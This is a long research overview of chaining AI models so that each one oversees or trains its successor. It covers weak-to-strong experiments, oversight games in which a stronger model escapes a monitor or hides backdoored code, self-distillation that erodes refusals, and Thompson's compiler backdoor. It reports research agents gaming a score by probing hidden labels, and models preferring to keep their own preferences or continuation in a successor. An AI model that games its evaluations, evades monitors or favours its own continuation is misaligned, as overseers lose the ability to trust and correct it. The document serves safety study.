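The team used models from the GPT-4 family, and the largest had about ten million times as much pretraining computation as the smallest. Students almost always beat their teachers, but the margin varied widely.

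| Task | Share of the gap recovered by simple training | Effect of a larger gap | Effect of adding intermediate models |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22 language tests, such as judging sentiment or common sense | Over 20% even with very weak teachers, often over 50% for the largest students | Steady or better | Small improvement |
| Chess puzzles | Near zero with the weakest teachers, over 40% for some small gaps | Worse | Clear improvement |
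| Predicting which ChatGPT answer people prefer | About 10%, almost never over 20% | Little change | None |

The last column shows a direct test of bootstrapping. The team had each model teach a slightly larger one, with two intermediate models between the smallest and the largest, instead of having the smallest teach the largest directly. This helped in chess, where a large gap had been the problem, but not in predicting preferences, where even small gaps gave poor results. Small steps therefore help when supervision fails because the gap is too large, but predicting preferences, the task closest to alignment, failed for some other reason.

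Burns and colleagues got much better results on the language tests by rewarding the student for confidence in its own answers, even when they contradicted the teacher's. With the weakest teacher and the strongest student, this raised the typical PGR from about 25% to nearly 80%. OpenAI reported that GPT-4, taught by a model at the level of GPT-2 from 2019, typically performed between GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, but that the method still didn't work on ChatGPT preference data. The method is also awkward for alignment because it relies on the student's own answers being better than the teacher's. That is usually true of factual questions, but a student with a slightly wrong aim would become more confident in that aim too.

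When the gap was large, students often improved early in training and then got worse as they began to copy the teacher's mistakes. Stopping at the best moment would have helped, but finding that moment required knowing the correct answers. Larger students copied fewer of the teacher's mistakes than smaller ones did, which is encouraging.

Burns and colleagues gave two reasons why the real problem may be harder. Future models will probably be very good at imitating people, so a student could learn to say what its human teacher would say, whereas a small model's mistakes may be harder for today's students to imitate. Today's models were also trained on vast amounts of text by people who could do these tasks well. No such text exists for abilities beyond human level, so weak labels may draw out those abilities less easily.

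### What later experiments added

EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, tried several methods for improving the student and found possible signs of consistent improvement only from the confidence method. In the theoretical framework of *Limitations of refinement methods for weak to strong generalization* (2025), training on weak labels doesn't lead the student to the right answer, however much data it gets, because both the labels and the student's earlier training are biased. In one of the paper's experiments, GPT-3.5 Turbo learned no mathematical reasoning from weaker models.

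*An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) stresses that the student gains most from an intermediate number of teacher-labelled examples. It cites large studies of language models in which adding more examples eventually wiped out the gain, even when the student was much more capable than the teacher. A developer who doubled the supervision to be safe could therefore end up with a student closer to its flawed teacher.

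*Quadratic Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Networks via Random Matrix Theory* (Oliveira and Paquette, 2026) gives a more hopeful theoretical result for simple two-layer networks, where a wider network is a stronger one. Under certain assumptions, the student's error scales as the square of the teacher's. Ignoring constants, a teacher with 10% error produces a student with 1% error, and a teacher with 30% error produces one with 9%. A chain of such steps would reduce error very quickly, but a poor first teacher would leave later errors much higher. For other kinds of problem and other lengths of training, the paper finds smaller gains or none.

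*Trust Functions* (2026) reports an experiment in which each student model became the next one's teacher, starting at 0.6 billion parameters and ending at 14 billion. The models played strategy games. In one version the students learned from all of the teacher's labels, and in the other a filter kept only the labels that seemed trustworthy.

| Method | 4-billion model | 8-billion model | 14-billion model |
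|---|---|---|---|
| All labels | 30.1 | 34.2 | 39.1 |
| Trusted labels only | 36.9 | 40.1 | 48.2 |

Filtering helped at every stage, by about 7 points at first, 6 in the middle and 9 at the end, when the filtered chain even beat training on correct answers. Part of the rise along each row would have happened anyway, since each model is larger than the last. The experiment measures skill at games, so it provides little evidence about whether a chain preserves good intentions.

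*Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, by Wen, Qiu and colleagues, describes the April 2026 experiment in which agents recovered 97% of the gap. The weak teacher had 0.5 billion parameters and the student had 4 billion. The task was to predict which of two chat answers people would prefer, much like the task on which Burns and colleagues had their worst results. Nine agents built on Claude Opus 4.6 worked in parallel and shared their findings. They did better when the researchers assigned each agent a different direction, because otherwise most drifted towards the same few ideas.

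Several of the winning methods used the student's knowledge to choose which of the teacher's labels to trust. One looked inside the student for a pattern that seemed to mark true statements, then gave more weight to examples where that pattern matched the teacher's label. The best method also worked on mathematics and coding problems that the agents hadn't used to develop it. A second good method worked on mathematics but failed on code, where the student's knowledge was weaker. When the team tried another successful method on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's full training system, the score rose by half a point, which is within the noise.

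The agents also cheated in ways the researchers had not predicted. On the mathematics problems, one agent noticed that the most common answer was usually right, so it could ignore the teacher. Others changed one answer at a time and watched the score to work out the hidden labels. Agents could submit as many attempts as they liked, so the 0.97 probably overstates the method's performance somewhat, and the tests on new subjects are better evidence. The experiment shows that a large gap on a given task can be caused by a poor method. It is less clear whether a developer without the correct answers could tell if a method had really improved or the agent had found a better way to cheat.

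### Oversight as a game against a stronger player

In all these experiments the student is cooperative. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, studied what happens when the stronger system tries to evade oversight. They had language models play both the stronger system, which they call the Houdini, and its overseer, the Guard, in four games.

In Mafia, five villagers try to identify the player who is secretly eliminating them. Debate follows the method described earlier, with the Guard as the judge. In Backdoor Code, the Houdini hides a flaw in a program and the Guard inspects it. In Wargames, an AI at a fictional company tries to escape while a monitor tries to stop it, and a third model narrates the events and decides who won.

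Each model received one rating as a Guard and another as a Houdini. The standard chess formula then gives the Guard's chance of winning:

P(Guard wins) = 1 / (1 + 10^((Houdini's rating − Guard's rating)/400))

The Guard wins half the time when the ratings are equal, 24% of the time when the Houdini is 200 points ahead, and 9% when it is 400 points ahead. Engels and colleagues then compared these ratings with each model's general rating on Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote on which of two answers is better.

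The games differed in which side gained more from general ability. In Debate, more capable judges did better on one set of questions, while more capable debaters gained almost nothing. Wargames was similar, and in Mafia both sides improved, but the villagers improved faster. In Backdoor Code the pattern reversed, with Houdinis improving quickly and Guards hardly at all. The more capable Houdinis were more likely to produce a flaw that worked, but no better at disguising a working flaw.

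Engels and colleagues used these trends to estimate how often oversight would succeed against a Houdini 400 general points above the first trusted Guard. Even with the best possible number of intermediate overseers, the estimated success rates were 51.7% for Debate, 13.5% for Mafia, 10.0% for Backdoor Code and 9.4% for Wargames. Random guessing would succeed 50% of the time in Debate, so none of these results is reassuring. Success rates generally fell further as the gap grew.

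### How many steps are best

In the nested version, a trusted Guard oversees a slightly stronger system, which then becomes the Guard for the next one. Adding rounds makes each round safer by narrowing the capability gap between the Guard and the system it oversees, but it also adds chances to fail, because every round has to succeed.

The table applies the formula from Engels and colleagues to invented cases and shows when the extra rounds are worth having. It assumes that the total gap is 800 general points and that each general point adds one point to a system's rating in either role. The columns differ in how far a Guard is rated above a Houdini of the same general ability.

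| Number of steps | Gap per step | No head start | Guard 400 points ahead | Guard 800 points ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 800 | 1.0% | 9% | 50% |
| 2 | 400 | 0.8% | 25% | 83% |
| 4 | 200 | 0.3% | 33% | 88% |
| 10 | 80 | under 0.1% | 23% | 85% |

With no head start, the Guard loses each step more than half the time, however small the gap, so a single step is best, as Engels and colleagues proved. With a head start of 400 points, four steps are much better than one, but ten are worse than four. When the head start is very large, they found that the best number of steps is the total gap divided by about 174 points.

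Shrinking the gap between generations can't fix a kind of oversight in which catching a problem is harder than hiding it. In Backdoor Code, the best number of steps rises to two and then drops back to one as the total gap grows, because the Houdini's ability overtakes the Guard's. A developer would do better to look first for checks that favour the overseer, and then choose the size of the steps.

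Engels and colleagues measured only single rounds and assumed that the results multiply. Real rounds could share a weakness, or a later Guard could catch something an earlier one missed. The models also played the part of a deceiver only because a prompt told them to, and the estimates extend fitted lines to models stronger than those tested. As a rough guide, a Guard would need a lead of about 800 points to reach the 99% per round in the earlier illustration.

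### How big real jumps have been

Since September 2024, the best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index has risen by about 14 points a year, according to Epoch AI. The gaps between successive models from the same company have been smaller. OpenAI's o1 scored 142.7 in December 2024, o3 scored 147.1 in April 2025 and GPT-5 scored 150 that August. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 144.6 in March 2025, and Gemini 3 Pro scored 154.0 in November, about nine points higher.

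Some of these differences are hardly larger than the uncertainty in the scores. Epoch AI gives Gemini 3 Pro a range of 151.5 to 158.4, and the ranges for o1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro overlap. Epoch AI also notes that GPT-4 led the index for about a year, but no model since has led for much more than three months. Frequent releases help the chain because they give a developer many intermediate models to use as overseers.

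But the relevant gap is between the newest model and the newest one that people have good reason to trust. If establishing that trust takes six months, the overseer will be about seven points behind the frontier. If it takes a year, the overseer will be 14 points behind, which is more than the difference between o1 and Gemini 3 Pro. Slow safety assessments therefore widen the gap even if each release improves only modestly.

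Other measures give different sizes for the same jump. METR (2026) changed its set of tasks in January, which raised its estimate for GPT-5 by 55% and for Claude Opus 4.5 by only 11%. On the new tasks, Opus 4.5 could do work that takes people 320 minutes, compared with 214 for GPT-5, a ratio of 1.5. Without these revisions, the ratio is about 2.1. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* also states that estimates above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks, so this measure is least reliable for the most capable models.

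In September 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that compares AI models, scored GPT-6 Astra six points above GPT-5.6 Sol on its index. On an earlier version of the index, the two models' reported scores were almost equal, at 61.2 and 60.9. With a maximum allowed gap of five points, Astra would have been approved on the earlier version and stopped on the later one.

A developer who tracks only a combined score could also miss a large jump in one ability. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* gives a rough time horizon of 15 to 40 minutes on tasks the model has to solve without writing out its reasoning. Astra solved so many of the tasks that the true figure could be anywhere from eight minutes to an hour. An earlier forecast by the same team, based on data up to April 2026, had a median of seven minutes by 2028 and 30 minutes by the end of the decade. This ability matters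 for oversight because people and monitoring systems often rely on reading a model's written reasoning.

### Smooth difficulty or thresholds

General ability has risen fairly steadily, apart from a change of pace in 2024 that Epoch AI links roughly to the arrival of reasoning models. The difficulty of supervision need not rise as smoothly. Engels and colleagues tested this with a counting game in which players take turns adding one to four to a total, and the first to reach 21 wins. The weakest models played no better with slightly more general ability. Above a certain level, more capable models played better, until they played perfectly.

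The same pattern would help the chain in some cases and hurt it in others. An overseer that hasn't reached the level a task requires may be useless at it, even if it is only slightly less capable than the system it oversees. If both systems can do a task perfectly, any remaining gap between them doesn't matter for that task. This may be true of checking a formal proof, but it probably isn't true of judging whether an experiment is evidence about a future system.

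The most important threshold is when people can no longer judge the work themselves. Burns and colleagues give the example of a model that writes a million lines of extremely complicated code, which nobody could reliably check for safety or honesty. Human ability stays roughly the same from one round to the next, so if each agent is seven points ahead of the last, the newest agent's lead over the people in charge grows by seven points every round, even though its lead over the previous agent stays constant.

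Better tools can make up for some of this. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) defines the "oversight gap" as the difference between the oversight that AI research needs and the oversight it gets. People can oversee more with better monitoring or more expertise, but a company may also decide not to pay for oversight it could have had. The threshold therefore depends partly on the developer's choices, and a developer could cross it early by cutting the number of reviewers.

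Neither side has good evidence here. Steady gains on general tests don't rule out a threshold beyond which supervision fails, and they don't support Soares's claim that a sudden jump is unavoidable. The weak-to-strong experiments mostly use tasks that people can do well, with models that learned from human text, so they were run below the threshold that matters most.

### An experiment to find a safe gap

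A useful experiment would extend the earlier test, in which auditors look for models with planted flaws, to a family of models of increasing ability. Weaker models would audit stronger ones and would also have to train the flaws away. Researchers would record how often the weaker models succeeded at each gap in ability. They would also need to run a version in which the flawed models try to avoid detection.

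The team should repeat the measurement at several levels of ability. If a gap of five points is safe both between two weak models and between two strong ones, the team has some reason to extend the rule to the next generation. If the safe gap keeps shrinking, the developer needs smaller steps each time, and the chain may become too slow to be practical. The team could then test the rule by predicting a new model's success rate before trying it, because a rule that only explains old results would be a poor guide.

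Next, the team would compare whole chains of two, four and eight steps that cover the same total gap. Engels and colleagues assume that the results of separate rounds multiply, which the comparison would test. If failures in different rounds tended to share a cause, the best number of steps would differ from the one their formula gives.

People would have to take part as well. In the tests with non-expert supervisors that Bowkis and colleagues propose, people would supervise work beyond their expertise while someone else still knew the answers. The team could also remove expert writing on one subject from a model's pretraining data, to see whether a weak teacher can still draw out good work when the student has never seen any. Both tests only imitate the real case, because the experts would still be human.

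A safe gap found this way would apply only to the flaws the team planted and the checks it used. A developer could reasonably use it as an upper limit on the increase in capability from one generation to the next, and pause to measure again whenever a single ability, such as reasoning without writing anything down, rose much faster than the overall score.

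## Does the goal drift when models learn from models?

Limiting the capability gap keeps each generation close to the one before it, but it doesn't keep the latest generation close to what people originally meant. Suppose a bank wants its AI adviser to warn customers about the risks of a loan. Agent 1 mentions every risk a customer might care about. Agent 2 learns from Agent 1's ratings, which mark long answers down slightly, so it leaves out the unlikely risks. Agent 3 leaves out the risks that customers rarely ask about. By Agent 6, customers hear about a risk only if they ask. Each agent would approve of its successor, and the bank would see little wrong if it compared each agent only with the one before. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) compares the process to photocopying a photocopy.

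### What the successor is aligned to

How easily the goal drifts depends on the standard developers use in each round. They could align Agent N+1 to Agent N's judgement, for example by training it on Agent N's ratings. This is cheap because it needs no people, but Agent N's mistakes then become part of the definition of good behaviour.

Developers could instead use a written specification, such as the constitution in which Anthropic describes the values and character it wants Claude to have. The words stay the same from round to round, but in an automated chain Agent N would decide what they mean in each case. A rule that the bank's adviser must mention "material" risks could stay unchanged through all six rounds while the agents counted fewer and fewer risks as material. The text may not be fully independent of the chain either. People wrote most of the constitution, but several Claude models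 contributed to it, according to Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues in *Claude's constitution*.

Or human judgement could remain the standard, with Agent N only helping people apply it, as Arthur helps Hugh in Christiano's scheme. Most versions of bootstrapping intend this. If the bank's managers read whole conversations while an assistant pointed out what was missing, they would probably notice the shrinking warnings. But managers who approve Agent N's summaries without reading any conversations are in effect relying on Agent N's judgement again, perhaps without realising it.

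### Refusals that wear away

Abdel Sadek, Di Gennaro and Yang (2026), in *Progressive Misalignment Can Emerge from Benign Recursive Self-Distillation*, showed how a model can lose its alignment by learning from itself. In self-distillation, a developer gives a model a request along with extra text, such as a hint or a comment on its answer, then trains the same model to respond that way without the extra text. The model can absorb a useful hint this way. In the recursive version, each updated model becomes the teacher for the next update, so both the teacher and what it teaches keep changing.

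The researchers used two open models with 14 billion parameters, Qwen3 and Phi-4, and 20 harmful requests that both models refused or answered safely. The extra text was a harmless remark, either "Excellent" or "I like Owls". Before any training, adding these remarks either didn't change how likely the models were to refuse or made them more likely to. The researchers then measured how often the models complied with 440 other harmful requests from the SORRY-Bench benchmark. The table shows the results for "Excellent" when the teacher writes the answers.

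| Training | Qwen3: complied | Phi-4: complied |
|---|---|---|
| None | 31% | 26% |
| 20 harmful requests | 97% | 94% |
| 5 harmful requests and 15 random harmless ones | 72% | 90% |
| Harmless requests only, chosen by the researchers' method | 83% | 70% |
| 20 harmful requests, with a teacher that never changes | No rise | No rise |

Qwen3's compliance reached 97% after six passes through the 20 requests, or 120 small updates, and Phi-4's reached 94% after 80 updates. When the student wrote the answers and the teacher only corrected them, "Excellent" had a smaller effect, and compliance reached between 47% and 57%. When the researchers replaced the fixed remark with a simulated user who praised Qwen3's refusals, compliance still rose, to as much as 55%. It reached up to 64% when the simulated user instead stated a harmless preference, such as for clear explanations, before the teacher answered.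 A control remark, "Do not help with my request", caused no such rise.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues suspect that the remark slightly changes the first few words of an answer, where much of a model's safety training takes effect. The next teacher starts from the changed model and moves a little further. Their measurements fit this, since the models changed most in the opening words of their answers. Compliance also didn't rise when the same kind of lessons came from a teacher that stayed the same, which is stronger evidence.

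The effect grew steadily with size in Qwen3 models from 0.6 to 32 billion parameters. Compliance fell slightly in the smallest model and rose by 64 percentage points in the largest. This may be because larger models respond more strongly to extra text. The 14-billion-parameter models did as well as before on school mathematics and on following instructions, so a developer who tested only ability would have missed the change.

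Harmless requests can also cause the problem, although random ones didn't in the team's early trials. The researchers found ones that did by calculating which requests would push the model towards the answers of an already misaligned model. A developer would be unlikely to do this by accident, but developers do select training data for other purposes, and nobody knows whether choosing the best coding tasks, for example, could have a similar effect. Training on the 20 harmless requests that the same method rated safest lowered Qwen3's compliance but raised Phi-4's from 26% to 55% or 47%, depending on the source of the answers. Random harmless requests may therefore be less safe than the early trials suggested.

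These figures are poor estimates of what would happen in a leading company's training. The researchers tested two families of models, none larger than 32 billion parameters, and reported results for each model at the point where it complied most on held-out questions. They excluded versions that had begun to produce nonsense, as the models eventually did. A company would mix in other training, test whether the model still refused harmful requests, and repeat the safety training if it didn't. Each round in the experiment was also a single update, a much smaller change than a new generation of models. A model that complies with harmful requests is misaligned in an obvious way, unlike one that hides its aims.

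The experiment does undermine one assumption behind the chain. The first model and its answers were safe and the feedback was friendly, yet the process went wrong, and inspecting any of these in advance would not have revealed the problem. Developers who let models train on their own output need to rerun their safety tests during training, not only when they replace a model.

### Other evidence on direction

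Self-training seems to weaken safety in other settings too. *Your Agent May Misevolve* (2025) reports that every model it tested became less safe after training on its own data, and that safety kept declining as training continued. *SEABench* (2026) argues that this earlier work compared agents before and after they changed themselves without showing that the changes caused the failures. The refusal experiment answers this objection for one kind of training because its teacher did not change.

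Learning from models can also improve alignment. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained small models from scratch on text that included about 1% documents written by other AI models. When the documents described AIs behaving well in high-stakes situations, the share of misaligned choices on a set of test questions fell from 45% to 9%. When the documents described AIs behaving badly, it rose to 51%. On questions that no document covered, the documents about good behavior still reduced the share from 40% to 6%. People decided what the documents would show, which probably matters more than who wrote them.

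In *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, Africa and Mani tested seven methods that train a model to give similar answers to related questions. They used 108 models to which researchers had deliberately given bad habits, and the outcomes varied significantly. Harmfulness doesn't change in one direction across ordinary product releases either. *Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs* (2026) compared eight releases from four families of models. Attempts to get harmful answers succeeded more often with newer GPT and Claude models (up 8% and 10%) and less often with newer Pixtral and Qwen models (down 7% and 5%), though Claude models remained the least harmful overall. Over only two or three generations, drift in a chain would therefore be hard to distinguish from ordinary variation between releases.

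### What human data can preserve

When each generation of models learns only from text the last one wrote, the text becomes more uniform and eventually useless, which researchers call model collapse. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a textbook, explains that rare events appear less often in each sample, so each generation learns a little less about them.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model mentions some rare situation once in every 1,000 documents. Each successor learns from 1,000 documents written by the model before it and reproduces exactly the frequencies it sees. The first successor has a 37% chance of seeing no document that mentions the situation, and then no later generation can learn about it. The chance that the situation vanishes within ten generations is about 84%. If developers include one original document that mentions the situation in every generation's training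 data, it can't vanish.

Rare situations matter a great deal for alignment because an AI seldom gets the chance to do something disastrous. But experiments on model collapse mostly measure text quality, so they are only indirect evidence of how an AI would behave in such a situation.

*The Ineliminable Anchor* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reproduces results from an experiment of this kind on a small language model. Versions that kept 10% of the original human text in each generation degraded less than versions that kept none. But the versions with human text were also trained for twice as long in each generation, so the difference can't be attributed entirely to that text.

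In *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026), collapse is unavoidable when synthetic data fully replaces real data, but not when even 1% of the data is real. *Context Collapse* (2026), a survey, cites a proof that as little as 0.1% synthetic data can stop a model from improving as it gets more data. Both results can be true, because a model can stop getting worse from one generation to the next and still not benefit from more data. Avoiding collapse is therefore not enough for a chain that needs each successor to be better than the last.

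*Learning from Synthetic Data without Model Collapse in Iterative Instruction Tuning* (2026) uses a method similar to the unchanging teacher. In each round, the researchers start again from the same base model and train it on all the verified data so far, so flaws in the previous model's weights can't pass directly to the next model. Companies get some of this protection when they pretrain a new model from scratch, mostly on human writing.

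But human writing is becoming harder to find. *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026) notes that AI text now appears even in the annotations that companies pay people to write. According to *SynthSentry* (2026), the known remedies for model collapse assume that the developer controls the training loop, knows which model produced the data, or has reliable labels. A company controls its own training runs, but it doesn't control the text on the internet.

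In some training loops, one model scores another's answers and then learns from the answers it scored. *Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates* (2026) points out that keeping real human data in the training mix doesn't stop this judge from drifting. It proposes mixing a fixed reference into every update of the judge and blocking updates that move the judge too far from it. But its tests on software tasks had no set of human preferences to serve as the reference, so the judge stayed close to a neutral starting point, which isn't the same as staying close to what people want.

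Training against a fixed record of human preferences also works only up to a point, as the Atari experiment with a frozen judging model showed. Westover and Khandelwal explain in an essay for Redwood Research that researchers who train a language model against a fixed judge therefore stop early, before the language model fills its answers with high-scoring words such as "wedding" and "family". A chain that optimised against the same human record in every round would also have to stop, unless people kept adding new judgements.

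### Where people have to come back in

Li and colleagues call a place where such judgements enter an AI system an anchor, and argue that one is needed wherever errors can compound. They give the example of a checker who must decide, from a scientific paper alone, whether a work it cites exists. A reference to an invented work can look identical to a reference to a real one, so the checker must give both the same verdict, and adding more checkers who see only the paper doesn't help. The answer has to come from outside the paper, in this case from a search of the literature.

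An AI system can't detect that its goal has drifted if its internal record looks just as it would have without the drift. More AI reviewers reading that record wouldn't help. This argument proves that some outside information is necessary, but a database could supply it. Li and colleagues need a separate reason to insist on people, and theirs is that an AI system meant to serve human purposes can't have the authority to decide what those purposes are. This reason would still apply if AI checkers were more accurate than people, because it concerns who is entitled to set the goal.

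They also calculate how far apart the checks can be. If each unit of work has a 95% chance of being right, there is a 51% chance that 13 units in a row contain no mistake. A developer who wants at least an even chance would therefore check every 13 units. If each check corrects a mistake 99% of the time, the chance that at least one of the eight checks in a 100-unit task fails to correct a mistake is at most 3.8%.

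By the same formula, a check has a 99% chance of correcting mistakes whether there is one small one or a hundred have accumulated. A single check at the end would therefore fail at most 1% of the time, which seems to favour waiting. But frequent checks are clearly better if mistakes become harder to undo as they build up, as they would beyond the rim of Clymer's bowl. The case for frequent human checks therefore depends on how quickly errors become hard to correct, which nobody has measured for a chain of AI generations.

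People may also be unreliable at keeping the goal from drifting. Li and colleagues cite an analysis of 106 experiments in which, on average, people working with AI did better than people alone but worse than the better of the two working alone. Some people overruled the AI's correct answers. A developer would have to measure how much human checks improve the results rather than assume that they do.

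### What models choose for their successors

Models that help build their successors may also prefer one standard to another. Hao and Ho (2026), in *The Role of Self-Concept in Language Models*, asked five open models to imagine that they had developed a more capable successor and were about to retire. The models could make the successor a continuation of themselves, an independent system that obeyed them before its operator, or an independent system that followed the operator.

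Before asking, the researchers had trained copies of each model on 1,200 short dialogues about what the word "I" meant for it. The dialogues contained no preferences or intentions. One copy, for example, learned that "I" meant its weights, and another learned that it meant the goal it pursued.

| What "I" meant | Own continuation | Obeys the old model first | Follows the operator |
|---|---|---|---|
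| No special training | 4% | 0% | 96% |
| Its weights | 11% | 4% | 85% |
| The running process | 10% | 4% | 86% |
| Its model family | 48% | 8% | 43% |
| Its goal | 44% | 10% | 46% |
| Its preferences | 43% | 17% | 41% |

The models that changed most were those whose "self" could continue in a successor. When Hao and Ho let the trained models adjust the successor's training data, the models increased the share that taught their own idea of themselves in 67% to 88% of answers.

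Almost all of the untrained models chose the operator, which looks reassuring. In another scenario without that option, the models had to decide whether the successor would keep their preferences or get different ones, and the untrained models chose their own 98% of the time. They may simply have seen no reason to prefer unspecified alternatives. Still, a developer who leaves the operator's wishes out of the instructions could get a successor that keeps its predecessor's preferences by default.

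All of these were hypothetical multiple-choice questions, and Hao and Ho trained each variant only once. A model might behave differently during a real training run than its answers suggest. Tice and colleagues' tests include a similar question, in which a model designing its successor can make it loyal to the developers' specification or secretly loyal to the current model. Running the same tests at successive points in a model's training would show whether its preference for the operator survives.

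### Measuring drift over many rounds

*SAHOO*, the monitoring framework that compares a model with its starting point, directly tests a drift limit. The researchers had an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model improve its work on 189 tasks, for up to 20 cycles each. They combined changes in meaning, wording, structure and overall distribution into one index and set a limit of 0.44. The index averaged 0.32 to 0.35 in the three kinds of task. It typically rose at first and levelled off after three to five cycles, as it would if each round removed part of the error it inherited.

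The model's scores rose by 18% in coding and 17% in mathematics, but only 4% in truthfulness, where it also broke the rules 170 times, mostly by making things up. The paper gives both 27.5% and 91.5% as the share of tasks that settled before the cycles ran out, so its figures should be read with caution. The index also measures how much the outputs changed, and an answer can change as much by getting much better as by getting worse.

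*Simulating the Evolution of Alignment and Values in Machine Intelligence* (2026) models many generations of AI systems that inherit beliefs, with occasional mutations, while developers keep the ones that score well on alignment tests. Most strategies ended with deceptive systems that scored highly. Only a combination of improving evaluators and tests that adapted to the systems produced significant gains on all three of the study's measures. The results depend on the simulation's assumptions, but they are consistent with Westover and Khandelwal's view that a fixed test loses its value when systems are selected against it for long enough.

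### Telling correction from drift

People change their minds, often for good reasons, and a chain of models that kept its original goals exactly would preserve people's mistakes too. Anthropic seems to accept this. In *Claude's new constitution*, it calls the document its current thinking and "no doubt flawed", and asks Claude not to undermine human oversight "during the current phase of development". If a later Claude disagreed with part of the text, it might be right, but a measure of distance from the original would count the disagreement as drift whether or not it was right.

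A commenter on *Claude's new constitution* argues that giving an AI complicated goals of its own makes its refusals harder to interpret. When an AI is meant only to follow instructions, its refusal to cooperate is a clear sign that something has gone wrong. With an AI that has its own goals, the refusal might be a fault or a matter of conscience, so people lose a warning that could have led them to stop.

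*Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, treats a change of goal as acceptable only if people authorised it, and leaves open whether that condition can hold over long sequences of updates. On this view, the bank's managers revise the goal if they decide that customers prefer short warnings, but the adviser has drifted if it shortens the warnings by itself, even if the wording is identical. The rule is clear and a developer can audit it. But as Dai's worry about persuasive AI suggests, people might authorise a change only because Agent N talked them into it.

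A developer could look for this by using some judges who had never worked with the agents. These judges would compare the old and new behaviour without knowing which was which, then read the arguments for the change and the best case against it. If they preferred the new behaviour before reading anything, the agents can't have persuaded them. If they preferred it only after reading Agent N's arguments, the developer would have to check whether those arguments convinced experts who had time to look for faults.

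Running several chains from the same starting point would help distinguish random drift from systematic change. Chains that differed only in incidental ways, such as the order of the training data, should end up in different places if the drift is random. If they all moved the same way, the cause would be systematic, but it could be a flaw they shared from the start, just as Qwen3 and Phi-4 both became more compliant when they learned from themselves. People outside the chain would still have to judge whether the new position was better.

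## Can a hidden flaw be inherited? The compiler precedent

A flaw already present in the first model of a chain might never show up as gradual drift. It could pass from one model to the next without appearing in any of the training material that people check. Computer security researchers realised about fifty years ago that ordinary software can pass on flaws this way, and they have since found a defence.

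### How people build compilers

Programmers write source code in languages such as C, which a trained person can read. A compiler is a program that translates source code into an executable, the long list of numeric instructions that the computer runs. Hardly anyone reads the executable of a large program, so people who want to know whether a program is safe read its source code and trust the compiler to translate it faithfully.

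A compiler is itself a program, and programmers often write a C compiler in C, so they need an existing C compiler to translate it. The first one has to be made another way, for example by writing a very simple compiler directly in machine instructions. After that, each version compiles the next, and programmers also call this bootstrapping. It is the closest engineering precedent for a chain of AI systems, because the old version helps to make the new one and can affect it in ways that the new version's source code doesn't show.

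### Thompson's planted flaw

Paul Karger and Roger Schell described the danger in 1974, in a security review of the Multics operating system for the US Air Force. Ken Thompson, one of the creators of Unix, made it famous with his Turing Award lecture, *Reflections on Trusting Trust* (1984), in which he built up the attack in three stages.

Thompson began with a program that prints an exact copy of its own source code. An English sentence can do something similar: Write the following twice, the second time in quotation marks: "Write the following twice, the second time in quotation marks:". Anyone who follows this instruction ends up with the same text. He pointed out that another program can easily write a self-copying program, and that the self-copying program can carry any amount of extra material, which it copies along with itself.

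The next stage shows how a compiler can pass on information that its source code no longer contains. C programmers write \n for a new line, and the compiler replaces it with the right numeric code. The compiler's own source code doesn't have to include that number. It can contain an instruction equivalent to "replace \n with \n", because the older compiler that translates this line supplies the number. Suppose a programmer wants to add \v for a vertical tab, whose code is 11. The old compiler rejects \v, so the programmer writes the number 11 into the source code, compiles it once and installs the result. The programmer can then replace the 11 with \v, because the new compiler accepts it. Every later compiler will still produce 11 for \v, even though the number is no longer in the source code.

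Finally, Thompson changed the compiler so that when it compiled the Unix program that checks passwords, it inserted code that also accepted a password he had chosen. Anybody reading the compiler's source code would have noticed this. He therefore made a second change, so that when the compiler compiled its own source code, it inserted both changes into the new compiler. He compiled this version once, installed it and deleted both changes from the source code. From then on, anyone who rebuilt the compiler from its clean source code got a compiler with the flaw.

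Thompson really did this to another group at Bell Labs, where he worked. According to *Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling* (Wheeler, 2009), he also altered the tool people would have used to inspect the executable, so that it hid the change. He never released the compiler outside the company. A bug in his code made the compiler one byte longer with every rebuild. The group noticed this and experimented until they broke the copying mechanism, though Thompson wasn't sure they ever understood what they had found.

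### Checking with an independent compiler

A corrupted compiler can pass a test that compiler developers already had. They build a compiler, use it to compile its own source code again, and check that the two results match. A corrupted compiler inserts the same flaw each time, so its results match too. Thompson's early version would have failed the test only because of the extra byte.

Wheeler, a computer security researcher, developed a better test, called diverse double-compiling, from an idea Henry Spencer had posted in a few sentences in 1998. The test uses a second compiler that the tester has reason to think doesn't contain the same attack.

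In a simplified example, compiler A is under suspicion and its source code looks clean. The source code describes a compiler that translates "double this number" into an instruction to add the number to itself. The independent compiler, T, translates the same phrase into an instruction to multiply by two. The tester uses T to compile A's source code, which produces a program called stage 1. Stage 1 contains multiply instructions because T built it, but it translates "double" into an addition because it does what A's source code describes. The tester then uses stage 1 to compile A's source code again, which produces stage 2.

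| Program | What built it | Its own instructions for doubling | How it translates "double" | Planted code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stage 1 | T | Multiply | Add | None |
| Stage 2 | Stage 1 | Add | Add | None |
| A, if it is honest | An honest earlier A | Add | Add | None |
| A, if it is corrupted | A corrupted earlier A | Add | Add | Present |

Stage 2 should match an honest A bit for bit, even though a different compiler, T, started the process, because the second compilation removes every trace of T's style. If A contains planted code, the two files differ.

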